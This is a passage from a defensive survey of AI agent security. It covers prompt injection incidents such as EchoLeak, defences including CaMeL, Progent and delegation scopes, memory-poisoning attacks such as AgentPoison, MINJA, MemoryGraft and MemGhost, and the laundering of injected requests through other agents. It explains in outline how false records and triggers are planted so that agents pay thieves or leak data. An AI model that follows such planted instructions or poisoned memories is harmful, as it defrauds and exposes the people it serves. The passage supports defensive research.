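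Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a commercial product had the weakness, but not that criminals used it.

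As Reddy and Gujral note, Copilot could not send email on its own. But data could still leave the company through the software that displayed Copilot's answers. A list of Copilot's permissions would have omitted this route and understated the danger. To work out what an attacker could gain, a defender has to consider side effects like this as well as the agent's tools.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the service's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its own computers. The flaw has also been fixed, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

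### Permissions for one task at a time

Some defences assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. The simplest gives the agent a new set of permissions for each task. In Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy for the tools the task needs. Software then checks every later tool call against that policy. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) includes a version that goes further by showing the agent only the approved tools.

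When the manager asks for a comparison of paper prices, the policy might allow the browser and the supplier records but not email. The assistant would then be unable to follow the hidden line on the price-comparison site, because doing so requires email. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, cites results for a recent version of Progent. In AgentDojo, 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded when a model wrote the policies, and none did when people wrote them. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 3.9 per cent succeeded when a model wrote the policies.

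Such a policy helps less when the task itself requires a dangerous tool. An assistant that handles invoices must be able to pay them, and nobody can write the correct amount into the policy before reading the invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control puts the restrictions on data. Each value carries an integrity label, which records how far to trust its source, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, rank sources from most to least trusted: fixed text in the agent's program, the user's request, results from outside tools, and the output of a model that has processed outside text. Let ℓ(x) be the rank of x, with higher numbers for less trusted sources. A value z computed from x and y then has

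ℓ(z) = max(ℓ(x), ℓ(y)).

An account number from the Harlow email therefore stays untrusted after the agent copies or reformats it, and a rule can forbid payments to untrusted accounts. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, while the subject and body of the new message pass a check for trusted text.

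Confidentiality labels could guard against EchoLeak. A rule that only employees may receive internal files would block any outside request containing the files' contents, provided that the check also covered the software that displays answers.

A language model's output does not show which parts of the context influenced a given sentence. If the context contains both trusted and untrusted text, it is safest to assume that everything the model writes depends on both. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a single untrusted item can therefore make the summary of many earlier steps untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or keeping untrusted results out of the context and referring to them by name.

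A system called RTBAS instead uses a model to judge which inputs an action depends on. Shah and Kathrotia report that it prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo with a small loss of utility. They also point out that a model that reads untrusted text to label it can itself be manipulated by an injection.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, never shows untrusted text to the model that plans. It combines information-flow labels with a design by Simon Willison that divides the work between two models.

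A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes the whole job as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the Harlow invoice, a simplified program might be:

```
email   = find_email("latest invoice from Harlow Paper")
amount  = extract("total due", email)
account = supplier_record("Harlow Paper").account
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a line needs a model to understand outside text, as the second line does here, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The privileged model receives neither the email nor the value. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the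 arguments and their tags.

The instruction in small print can no longer change the supplier records, because no line of the program changes them and nothing in the email can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and outside data can only influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. The email can still state a false total, so the policy might deny any payment above £500 if the amount came from an email.

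An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices at once and hold the rest for the manager, a sender can get paid at once by writing "urgent" on the invoice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this "branch steering" as a critical weakness in a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps are fallbacks that go unused in any given run. CaMeL also cannot ensure that a quarantined model's summary is true, so a misleading email can still produce a misleading report.

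Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 injected tasks each, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2 per cent succeeded when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attack success rates of 36.1 and 24.6 per cent without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test cannot show how much CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks, such as the revised injections in *BrowseSafe++*.

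On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off the policies on data, so these figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Stricter policies would probably block more legitimate work. The researchers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model must write code to handle a result before seeing one.

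Because CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches each tool call, a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, maps the paths the program could take and checks them against rules that apply to the whole job, such as requiring approval before any payment. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT does not count how many times a loop will run, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

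### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole instruction as trusted, so an injection in the database caused the notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

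Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. It reduced successful attacks to zero in the test described above and lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. It does not determine what permissions the second agent should have. Those permissions matter if an attack succeeds against any agent in the chain, including an attack carried in a false message from another agent.

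Existing standards for delegating access can record who acted for whom, but they do not reduce the permissions at each step. Muruaga proposes a rule that does. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both of them computes

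S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂),

where S₁ is the delegating agent's scope and S₂ is the scope of the recipient's role. A permission survives only if both scopes include it, and a prohibition in either scope still applies.

Suppose the assistant may use the supplier records, the ledger and the bank account, while the bookkeeping agent may use the supplier records, the ledger and payroll. When the bookkeeping agent works for the assistant, it may use only the supplier records and the ledger. An attacker who misleads the assistant then cannot reach payroll through the bookkeeping agent, which would otherwise be a second confused deputy.

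Agents in the chain also share limits on things like irreversible actions and computing costs, and whatever earlier agents have used counts toward the limits for later ones. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase from one delegation to the next. But if every role has the same broad scope, the last agent can reach as much as the first.

The prohibited combinations address attacks in which each step is permitted on its own. A ban on changing bank details and making a payment in the same session would stop the original Harlow fraud. But as Muruaga acknowledges, the record of past actions resets with each session, so an assistant that changed the details today could still pay the thief next month.

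Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs immediately after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results did not depend on whether a model resisted the attack. For InjecAgent, software checked whether the rules would block each attack.

| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money (AgentDojo) | 75–100% | 0% |
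| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Doing direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The rules stop thefts that require a forbidden combination of actions, but often fail when one permitted action is enough to do harm. Of the 18 attacks that got past the rules in AgentDojo, 12 created a calendar event during a task that allowed the same type of action. The results also depend on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9 per cent of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks meant to defeat the system, so outside testers may well find more gaps.

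### Whether the problem is new

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, argues that agents have a problem that capabilities solved 49 years ago. Much of this is right. CaMeL's labels draw on research from the 1970s and 1980s, and Muruaga traces the idea of narrowing permissions at each delegation to earlier work on capabilities. A company that gives its assistant unrestricted access to a bank account is making the kind of mistake Hardy described.

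Capabilities suited the compiler because its code determined what each output was for, so a programmer could attach one capability to the statistics and another to the debugging information. A flexible agent decides the purpose of each action as it runs, and injected text can change that decision. If the assistant held capabilities for both the supplier records and the bank account, an injection could still make it use them for the wrong purpose. CaMeL can apply the older methods because it first turns the user's request into a fixed program. Applying them to jobs that nobody can plan in advance remains an unsolved problem.

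### The cost in flexibility

Some jobs can't follow a fixed plan. A programming agent has to read an error message before it can determine what to repair, and an assistant returning faulty paper may have to follow the procedure on the supplier's website. CaMeL is also hard to adapt to new settings. *Evolution Under Fire* leaves it out of the comparison on a second benchmark because adapting it would have meant replacing the core of the defence.

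Less rigid systems also lose some utility. In Muruaga's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. With approvals, the success rate did not fall on the travel tasks, but it fell from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent on the banking tasks. Progent with policies written by hand did about as well on banking, at 59.7 per cent, and neither system let an attack through in that comparison.

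These losses are a good reason to match the restrictions to the job. If the assistant fails to pay an invoice, the manager usually has to pay it herself, which is a minor inconvenience compared with a theft. For open-ended research, a company could let the agent read widely but give it no means of sending anything out. Permissions can also change during a task. The newer version of Progent automatically accepts changes that narrow them and requires approval for changes that widen them. The losses may shrink as models improve, since the strongest models in the CaMeL tests generally lost less, but a drop of 13.4 points is still large for a company that relies on the agent every day.

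### Asking the user to approve

Many designs leave the difficult cases to a person. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that trade and make payments, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transactions within strict limits and asks people about exceptions. At level 2 it acts within a broader policy and people review its work periodically. At level 3 people set only the goals and general constraints. An office assistant that asks about every payment over £1,000 is roughly at level 1.

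Approving every request soon takes up the time the agent was meant to save. If the assistant made 150 requests a day and the manager spent 20 seconds on each, approvals would take her 50 minutes a day. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action more often than new users did.

The manager may also lack the information she needs to judge a request. A request to pay £480 to Harlow Paper looks the same whether the account number comes from last year's records or from this morning's email. If the assistant writes the explanation for the request, an injection can influence that too. A change to a supplier's record and a later payment may each seem reasonable when she reviews them separately, even if the combination is harmful. In EchoLeak, there was no tool call to approve, because the data left while the software was displaying an answer.

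Some approval steps exist only as text in the agent's instructions, such as "always ask before deleting", and the model can ignore them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that people write for agents, in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

Muruaga instead has software outside the model decide when to ask. It scores an action a from 0 to 1 for irreversibility ρ(a), reach B(a) and the sensitivity of the data s(a), and computes

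I(a) = w₁ρ(a) + w₂B(a) + w₃s(a),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect what the company cares about. If I(a) exceeds a threshold, the action needs an approval token. A low threshold produces many requests, and a high one lets more actions through without a person seeing them.

The token works once and only for the exact action, parameters and session that the person approved. If an injection changes the account number after the manager approves a payment, the token no longer matches and the software blocks the payment. This protects her decision from later changes, but she can still approve a payment to the thief if the request doesn't show her where the account number came from. The utility tests do not measure how often this would happen, because the simulated person granted approval whenever it was the only thing missing.

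## Memory that outlasts the session

Muruaga's ban on changing bank details and making a payment in the same session does not stop a payment made a month later. If an agent has memory, an attacker can exploit that delay by planting false information in its persistent state. The agent later retrieves the information and treats it as established fact. This is called memory poisoning, and attackers often do it through an injection.

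### Four places where an agent keeps information

Chu distinguishes four kinds of agent memory, which differ in how long they last and how their contents get back to the model.

The current context disappears at the end of the session unless the software saves it.

Agents use session notes to keep track of long jobs. When the context fills up, the software replaces older turns with a summary, which can omit details the user cares about. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. Attackers can also tamper with the summaries. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the security team Unit 42 used injections to insert malicious instructions into the session summaries of an Amazon Bedrock agent, and the instructions carried over into later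 sessions.

A long-term store keeps records across sessions, usually far too many to fit in the context, so the software has to search it. A separate model turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request q arrives, the software compares it with each record r,

sim(q, r) = E(q)·E(r) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(r)‖),

where E is the embedding, and puts the k most similar records into the context. Some systems also look for shared words. Neither method takes any account of whether a record is true. Other agents load their most important notes without searching. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps them in plain text files and reads the core ones at the start of every session, as The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) explains.

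Learned procedures are records of how the agent did a job before, such as the steps it took to pay an invoice. The agent imitates them when a similar job comes up. A false procedure that skips a check could therefore affect payments to every supplier, while a false account number affects payments to only one.

### One false record from planting to payment

Suppose the false Harlow email says that Harlow Paper has changed banks and gives an account ending in 4471, but contains no instructions. The assistant reads it while sorting mail and makes no payment that day. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint about this kind of attack, in which a web page or document plants a fake supplier, support contact or security rule in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports demonstrations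 against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle with two equations. Let Mₜ be the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request, cₜ the recalled material and τₜ the full log of the session. Then

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where ρ is retrieval before the session starts and U is whatever the memory software does when it ends, such as extracting facts or merging entries.

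At the end of the mail-sorting session, U selects facts worth keeping. The manager would want the assistant to remember a supplier's new account number, so anyone checking this memory update would see a routine change to a real supplier's details.

The software later merges the note with others about Harlow into one entry: Harlow sells A4 paper and envelopes, invoices monthly, and has an account ending in 4471. The merge drops the words "according to an email", so the entry looks the same as one the manager dictated. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse and cite tests in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

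A month later, a genuine invoice for £480 arrives and the manager asks the assistant to pay it. The search correctly returns the Harlow record as the closest match. The assistant pays the usual supplier the usual amount, to the account on file. If the manager has to approve the payment, the request looks normal.

To discover the fraud, someone has to connect an email in one session with a payment in another. Chu points out that no single session contains evidence of both, so even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong in either log alone.

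### Four lengths of delay

Chu classifies attacks by the gap between when they are planted and when they cause harm. The office examples in the table are illustrations, and the last column gives Chu's view of how a defender could detect each kind of attack.

| Delay | Example in the office | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The assistant reads the false email and its next tool call pays the thief | Checks in real time |
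| Within a session | An email read at nine changes the plan, and the money leaves at eleven | Monitoring of the whole session |
| Across sessions | The account number enters memory in March and the payment follows in April | An audit of memory across sessions |
| Not bounded by sessions: drift | Months of slanted reviews gradually change which supplier the assistant recommends | Comparison of behaviour over hundreds of sessions |
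| Not bounded by sessions: dormant | A model trained on tampered data pays any invoice that contains a certain phrase | No memory audit can find it |

The classes differ in more than how long they last. A poisoned memory record and a hidden trigger in a model can both stay dormant for a year. An auditor could find and delete the record, but the trigger is somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Drift involves no planted item for an auditor to find.

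Under Chu's rules for sorting papers, a memory record that is retrieved only by a certain phrase counts as an attack across sessions. The rules reserve the last class for payloads in weights or training data and for drift. Chu's definition of that class would seem to include such a record, however, because it also mentions attacks that wait for an arbitrary trigger.

### How many harmful actions one record causes

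Let N be the number of tasks after the write, r the share of tasks that retrieve the false record, and a the share of those retrievals on which the agent acts. The expected number of harmful actions is

E = N × r × a.

If the assistant carries out 200 later tasks, retrieves the record in 5 per cent of them and acts on it in half of those cases, the expected number of harmful actions is E = 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5. If the assistant instead reads an injection once and then discards it, the expected number is 0.5, assuming the same chance of acting on it.

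As with repeated injections, the chance of avoiding all harm depends on whether the outcomes are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 99.4 per cent. If the model either always treats this record as true or never does, with equal probability, the office has a 50 per cent chance of about ten harmful actions and otherwise has none.

A defender can try to reduce any of the three factors. If somebody removes the record after 40 tasks, the expected number falls to one. If the false statement is in a file that the agent loads every time, r is 1 and the expected number rises to 100. The calculation assumes a single record, so the expected number may be too low if the agent copies that record into others.

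### Attacks that need less and less access

Early research assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) justified this assumption in *AgentPoison* by noting that outside companies host some stores and that some agents rely on unverified material such as Wikipedia pages. Each record they planted contained a short string of tokens, called a trigger, and an example of a harmful action. They used an algorithm to tune the trigger so that any request containing it would have an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from those of the genuine ones. The attack therefore also required the trigger to appear in the user's request. Tuning the trigger required access to an embedding model, but triggers tuned on one model often worked on others.

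The researchers tested three agents, running on GPT-3.5 or versions of Llama 3. They planted 20 records in a driving agent's store of about 23,000, 4 in a question-answering agent's store of about 10,000, and 2 in a health-record agent's store of about 700. On average, retrieval succeeded in 81.2 per cent of tests, and when it succeeded, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4 per cent of the time. The intended damage, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6 per cent of all tests. The abstract's claim of more than 80 per cent "attack success" therefore matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harm. Retrieval counted as successful only if every retrieved record was planted, so some of the damage presumably came from mixtures of planted and genuine records.

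*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that doesn't require direct access to the agent's memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker might aim to make a hospital's agent look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A.

The attacker starts with a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data are now saved under B. The agent notes the change in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the question, removing more of the claim each time. Each time, the agent finds its own earlier answers in memory and repeats the redirection. The last record contains an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks a similar question, the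 agent retrieves that record as an example to follow.

For each combination of agent and data, the researchers ran nine experiments with different pairs of patients, medicines, products or terms.

| Agent | Data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Patients (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records | Medicines (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
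| Shopping | Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

Injection success, the share of the attacker's own queries that produced the wrong reasoning, averaged 98.2 per cent. Attack success, the share of victims' later queries that did so, averaged 76.8 per cent. Chu gives only the 98.2 per cent, which is easy to mistake for a rate of harm. A later study of health-record agents gives "over 95" and "over 70" per cent, citing the paper under an earlier title. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, because if each had a separate one, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

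*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither a trigger nor a conversation with the agent. The attacker leaves a README file, the usual introduction to a software project, containing code that the agent runs. The code builds a store of 110 supposedly successful past jobs. Of these, 100 are sound and 10 recommend shortcuts, labeled "validated" and "safe", such as skipping checks or uploading data to an outside server.

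The test used a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. Over twelve ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9 per cent) were planted. Picking records at random would have given about 9 per cent. But Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the requests by hand, and some requests covered the same subjects as the planted records, such as anonymising data. They also counted only retrievals, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would have followed the bad advice. An agent that runs code from a stranger's file also already gives the attacker a more direct way to do damage.

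### Genuine records get in the way

An agent that has been in use for some time already holds genuine records, which can crowd out a planted one. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried MINJA on a health-record agent with two small models. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. With six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67 per cent and zero. They rose again to 38 and 27.27 per cent when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker had four attempts at planting instead of two. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison.

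This goes further than the evidence. The experiment used one pair of patients. Its search ranked records by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, fewest first. This favours genuine questions that mention only the victim's number. Nobody tested a store of a realistic size, or an attacker who adapts to one.

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Dong and colleagues did not use an empty memory either, because they mixed their attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, but none of those mentioned the victim. When they increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success on the patient data fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent. On the medicines it fell only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent, and on the shopping tasks it hardly changed. Attack success seems to depend on whether the memory holds good records that closely match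 the victim's question, and the total number of records may matter much less. If so, a false account number for Harlow, which the assistant has paid for two years, would compete with more good records than one for a supplier it has never dealt with.

A model may also retrieve a planted record and ignore it. In the Llama runs with genuine records, 99.95 per cent of injections succeeded but no attack did. Two Stanford students, Arora and Menon, found something similar in a course project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*. They trained an attacker to plant memories that an agent would store and retrieve, but an agent that could consult an authoritative tool often still gave the true answer. The office could therefore have the assistant take account numbers from a controlled supplier register and never from its own notes.

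*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one older attack, delivered through web pages, worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. Routine removal of duplicates from the agent's memory would prevent it.

Competition hardly matters, however, if the agent loads the false statement in every session. MemGhost, an attack described by The Hacker News, targets those core files. It uses a model trained to write a single email that gets the agent to save a false note without mentioning it in its reply. One planted note claimed that the user's daily limit for bank transfers had risen to $10,000. In 56 test cases, the whole sequence, including a changed answer in a later session, succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 working in the background, and 71.4 per cent of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet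 4.6. The tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user could see the agent's reply.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that, across ten agents without defences, poisoned memory changed the answer to the one the attacker wanted in 54.67 to 66.87 per cent of cases. The same agents completed 91 to 97 per cent of their tasks correctly when their memory had not been tampered with, so doing well on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist poisoning. Material that reached memory through tools or other agents did more harm than material that users typed.

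### Slow attacks in simulation

In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes studying delayed attacks with Hadis Karimipour. Their study, published in IEEE Access, tracked how 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks affected the agent over time. There were four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Attacks that drifted slowly or waited for a trigger could pass checks on individual steps and become visible only in later interactions.

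This is good evidence that a test can end too soon. A tester who plants a false record, sees the agent behave normally for three tasks and stops will miss any harm in the fourth. The iXBT article likewise recommends testing the memory write, the replies and the later tool calls as one sequence.

The study cannot show how common such attacks are, because its designers chose how many of each type to include. The 2,614 is the size of the collection they built, not a count of incidents. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need logs from a known number of working agents and a reliable way to recognise the poisoned ones, which is difficult when they behave normally most of the time.

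### Deciding what to remember

An agent without memory would be safe from these attacks but less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving memories freely improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more openings, and that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. Most defences made for memory therefore try to sort trustworthy records from untrustworthy ones.

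Information-flow control labels data within a single task. Provenance labels do the same for memory, recording where each piece of information came from and who could have changed it. These labels have to survive every merge and summary. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in the tests that showed authority collapse, storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But a model predicts these authority labels when it writes the memory, so an injection can mislead it, as it can in RTBAS.

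Software outside the model should record the source of each memory, because an attacker can write a false one. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record of a successful job with a secret key and later ignore any record without a valid signature, but they have not tested this. The signatures should block MemoryGraft, because the attacker does not have the key. Because a signature only verifies who wrote a record, they would probably not block MINJA, in which the agent itself writes the false record and would sign it.

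Monitoring how an agent uses its memory has proved no easier. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that looks for an agent recalling a memory and then sending something out. Across 13 models, it raised false alarms on 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless runs. Although this kind of theft requires both steps, they aren't enough to identify it, because uncompromised agents also look things up before they send an email.

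Quarantine means holding a new record apart until a person or an independent source confirms it. Its drawbacks depend on who or what decides which records to accept. Sunil and colleagues used a language model to give each candidate record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

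Dong and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. With a prompt written for attacks on patient data, it caught 131 of those 135 attacks but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the 135 attacks on patient data but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

*MemPoison* reports a better balance for one method of cleaning memory, which left 92.98 per cent of clean tasks correct. Attacks still succeeded 27.27 per cent of the time overall, from 8.36 per cent at the lowest of three levels to 36.99 per cent at the highest. Another approach, A-MemGuard, looks for memories that disagree with the consensus of similar ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that this cannot work for a memory made up of separate facts, such as account numbers, because they have no lines of reasoning to compare.

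The office could avoid most of this by quarantining only a few kinds of record. If the assistant saves 200 notes a month and three of them change a supplier's bank details, the manager can ring three suppliers to check. She would have to use the phone numbers in her own files, since the email may contain a false one too.

### Expiry, revocation and rollback

Some false records will get through, so a defender also needs ways to limit how long they last. One way is to have the agent stop using an entry after a set time unless someone renews it. This reduces N in the calculation above, but it also makes the assistant forget genuine details. Sunil and colleagues built a system that gradually lowers the trust scores of old entries. In a simulated search, it would still have excluded none of the 82 entries it had accepted, because they all started with a perfect score. Dong and colleagues note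 that an attacker can also plant a record immediately before the victim's request.

Revocation marks an entry as no longer valid, so that later searches skip it. It is useful even without an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy. But if a new statement always revoked the older ones it contradicted, the thief's account number would revoke Harlow's real one. A sensible rule would let a source revoke only entries from equally or less trusted sources.

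Rollback returns the agent to an earlier saved state. The office would lose any genuine work done since then, and the bank would not return the £480. Shah and Kathrotia also report a way to reduce irreversible mistakes by holding outgoing actions in a buffer until a check has passed.

Rollback can also miss a copy of the state. To save time, the server running a model often keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. In tests on seven families of open-weight models, calculations left over from an abandoned branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the branch's text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case, as did restoring a snapshot of it. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after part of it is cancelled.

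Their own system records every transfer of state so an investigator can trace an action to its source. The checks that need no model, such as comparing identifiers, take microseconds, but checking whether a summary has preserved the user's constraints takes an extra model call.

### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose the manager discovers the fraud in July and deletes the false Harlow record from March. In the *MemoryDojo* equations, the new memory Mₜ depends on both the old memory and the session log τₜ. When the assistant retrieved the record in April, the account number entered that session's log, and the assistant saved a new note that it had paid Harlow £480 to the account ending in 4471. In June it repeated the number in a quarterly summary of suppliers. It may also have saved the April payment as an example of how to pay Harlow. The deletion removes none of these, and the next search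 for Harlow's bank details will return one of them.

To clean the memory, the manager needs to know which entries came from which. The software can record this as a graph, with an arrow from each entry to every entry written while it was in the context. Every entry reachable by arrows from the false record is then suspect. In the earlier example, 10 of the 200 later tasks retrieved the record, so the notes from those 10 tasks come first, followed by anything written with those notes in the context.

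Gaps in the graph let copies escape. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that used such records to block leaks between memories and had to capture 75 to 90 per cent of the links before it stopped the leaks the researchers had measured. They also recommend keeping the parts of session logs that feed a memory for as long as the memory itself, which takes storage and keeps private correspondence for longer. The logs also help with repair. A summary that covers forty suppliers is mostly correct, so the company would do better to rewrite it from clean sources than to delete it, but it can do that only if it has kept those sources.

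## Messages from other agents and tools from third parties

The manager's graph of suspect entries covers only the assistant's own memory. In April the assistant also told the bookkeeping agent which account it had paid, so the thief's account number is now in that agent's memory. The bookkeeping agent may send the number back long after the manager has cleaned the assistant's memory, and the assistant will then receive it as new information from a fellow agent.

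### Why a colleague's message carries weight

An attack can also begin with the bookkeeping agent. Suppose it collects suppliers' statements from a web portal, and someone has added a line to Harlow's statement telling customers to switch to the account ending in 4471. The bookkeeping agent has no permission to edit supplier records, so it tells the office assistant that Harlow's bank details are out of date and asks it to correct them and pay the £480 still owing, which the assistant does.

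If the assistant had opened the portal itself, its software could have marked the page as outside text, a detector might have checked it, and the model's training would have given it some resistance to any injected instructions. A message from the bookkeeping agent can avoid all three defenses. The manager told the assistant to work with that agent, so the assistant should normally act on its requests. This request also lacks the odd phrasing that reveals many injections. It may arrive in the part of the context meant for instructions, as the injected text did in the multi-agent test that broke CaMeL.

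Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, compare this to laundering because the attacker's request comes out looking like a report from a trusted agent. They distinguish the data an agent fetches from metadata, such as progress reports and error messages, which helps determine which agent acts next. Metadata can redirect the whole system, and a language model cannot reliably tell it from data.

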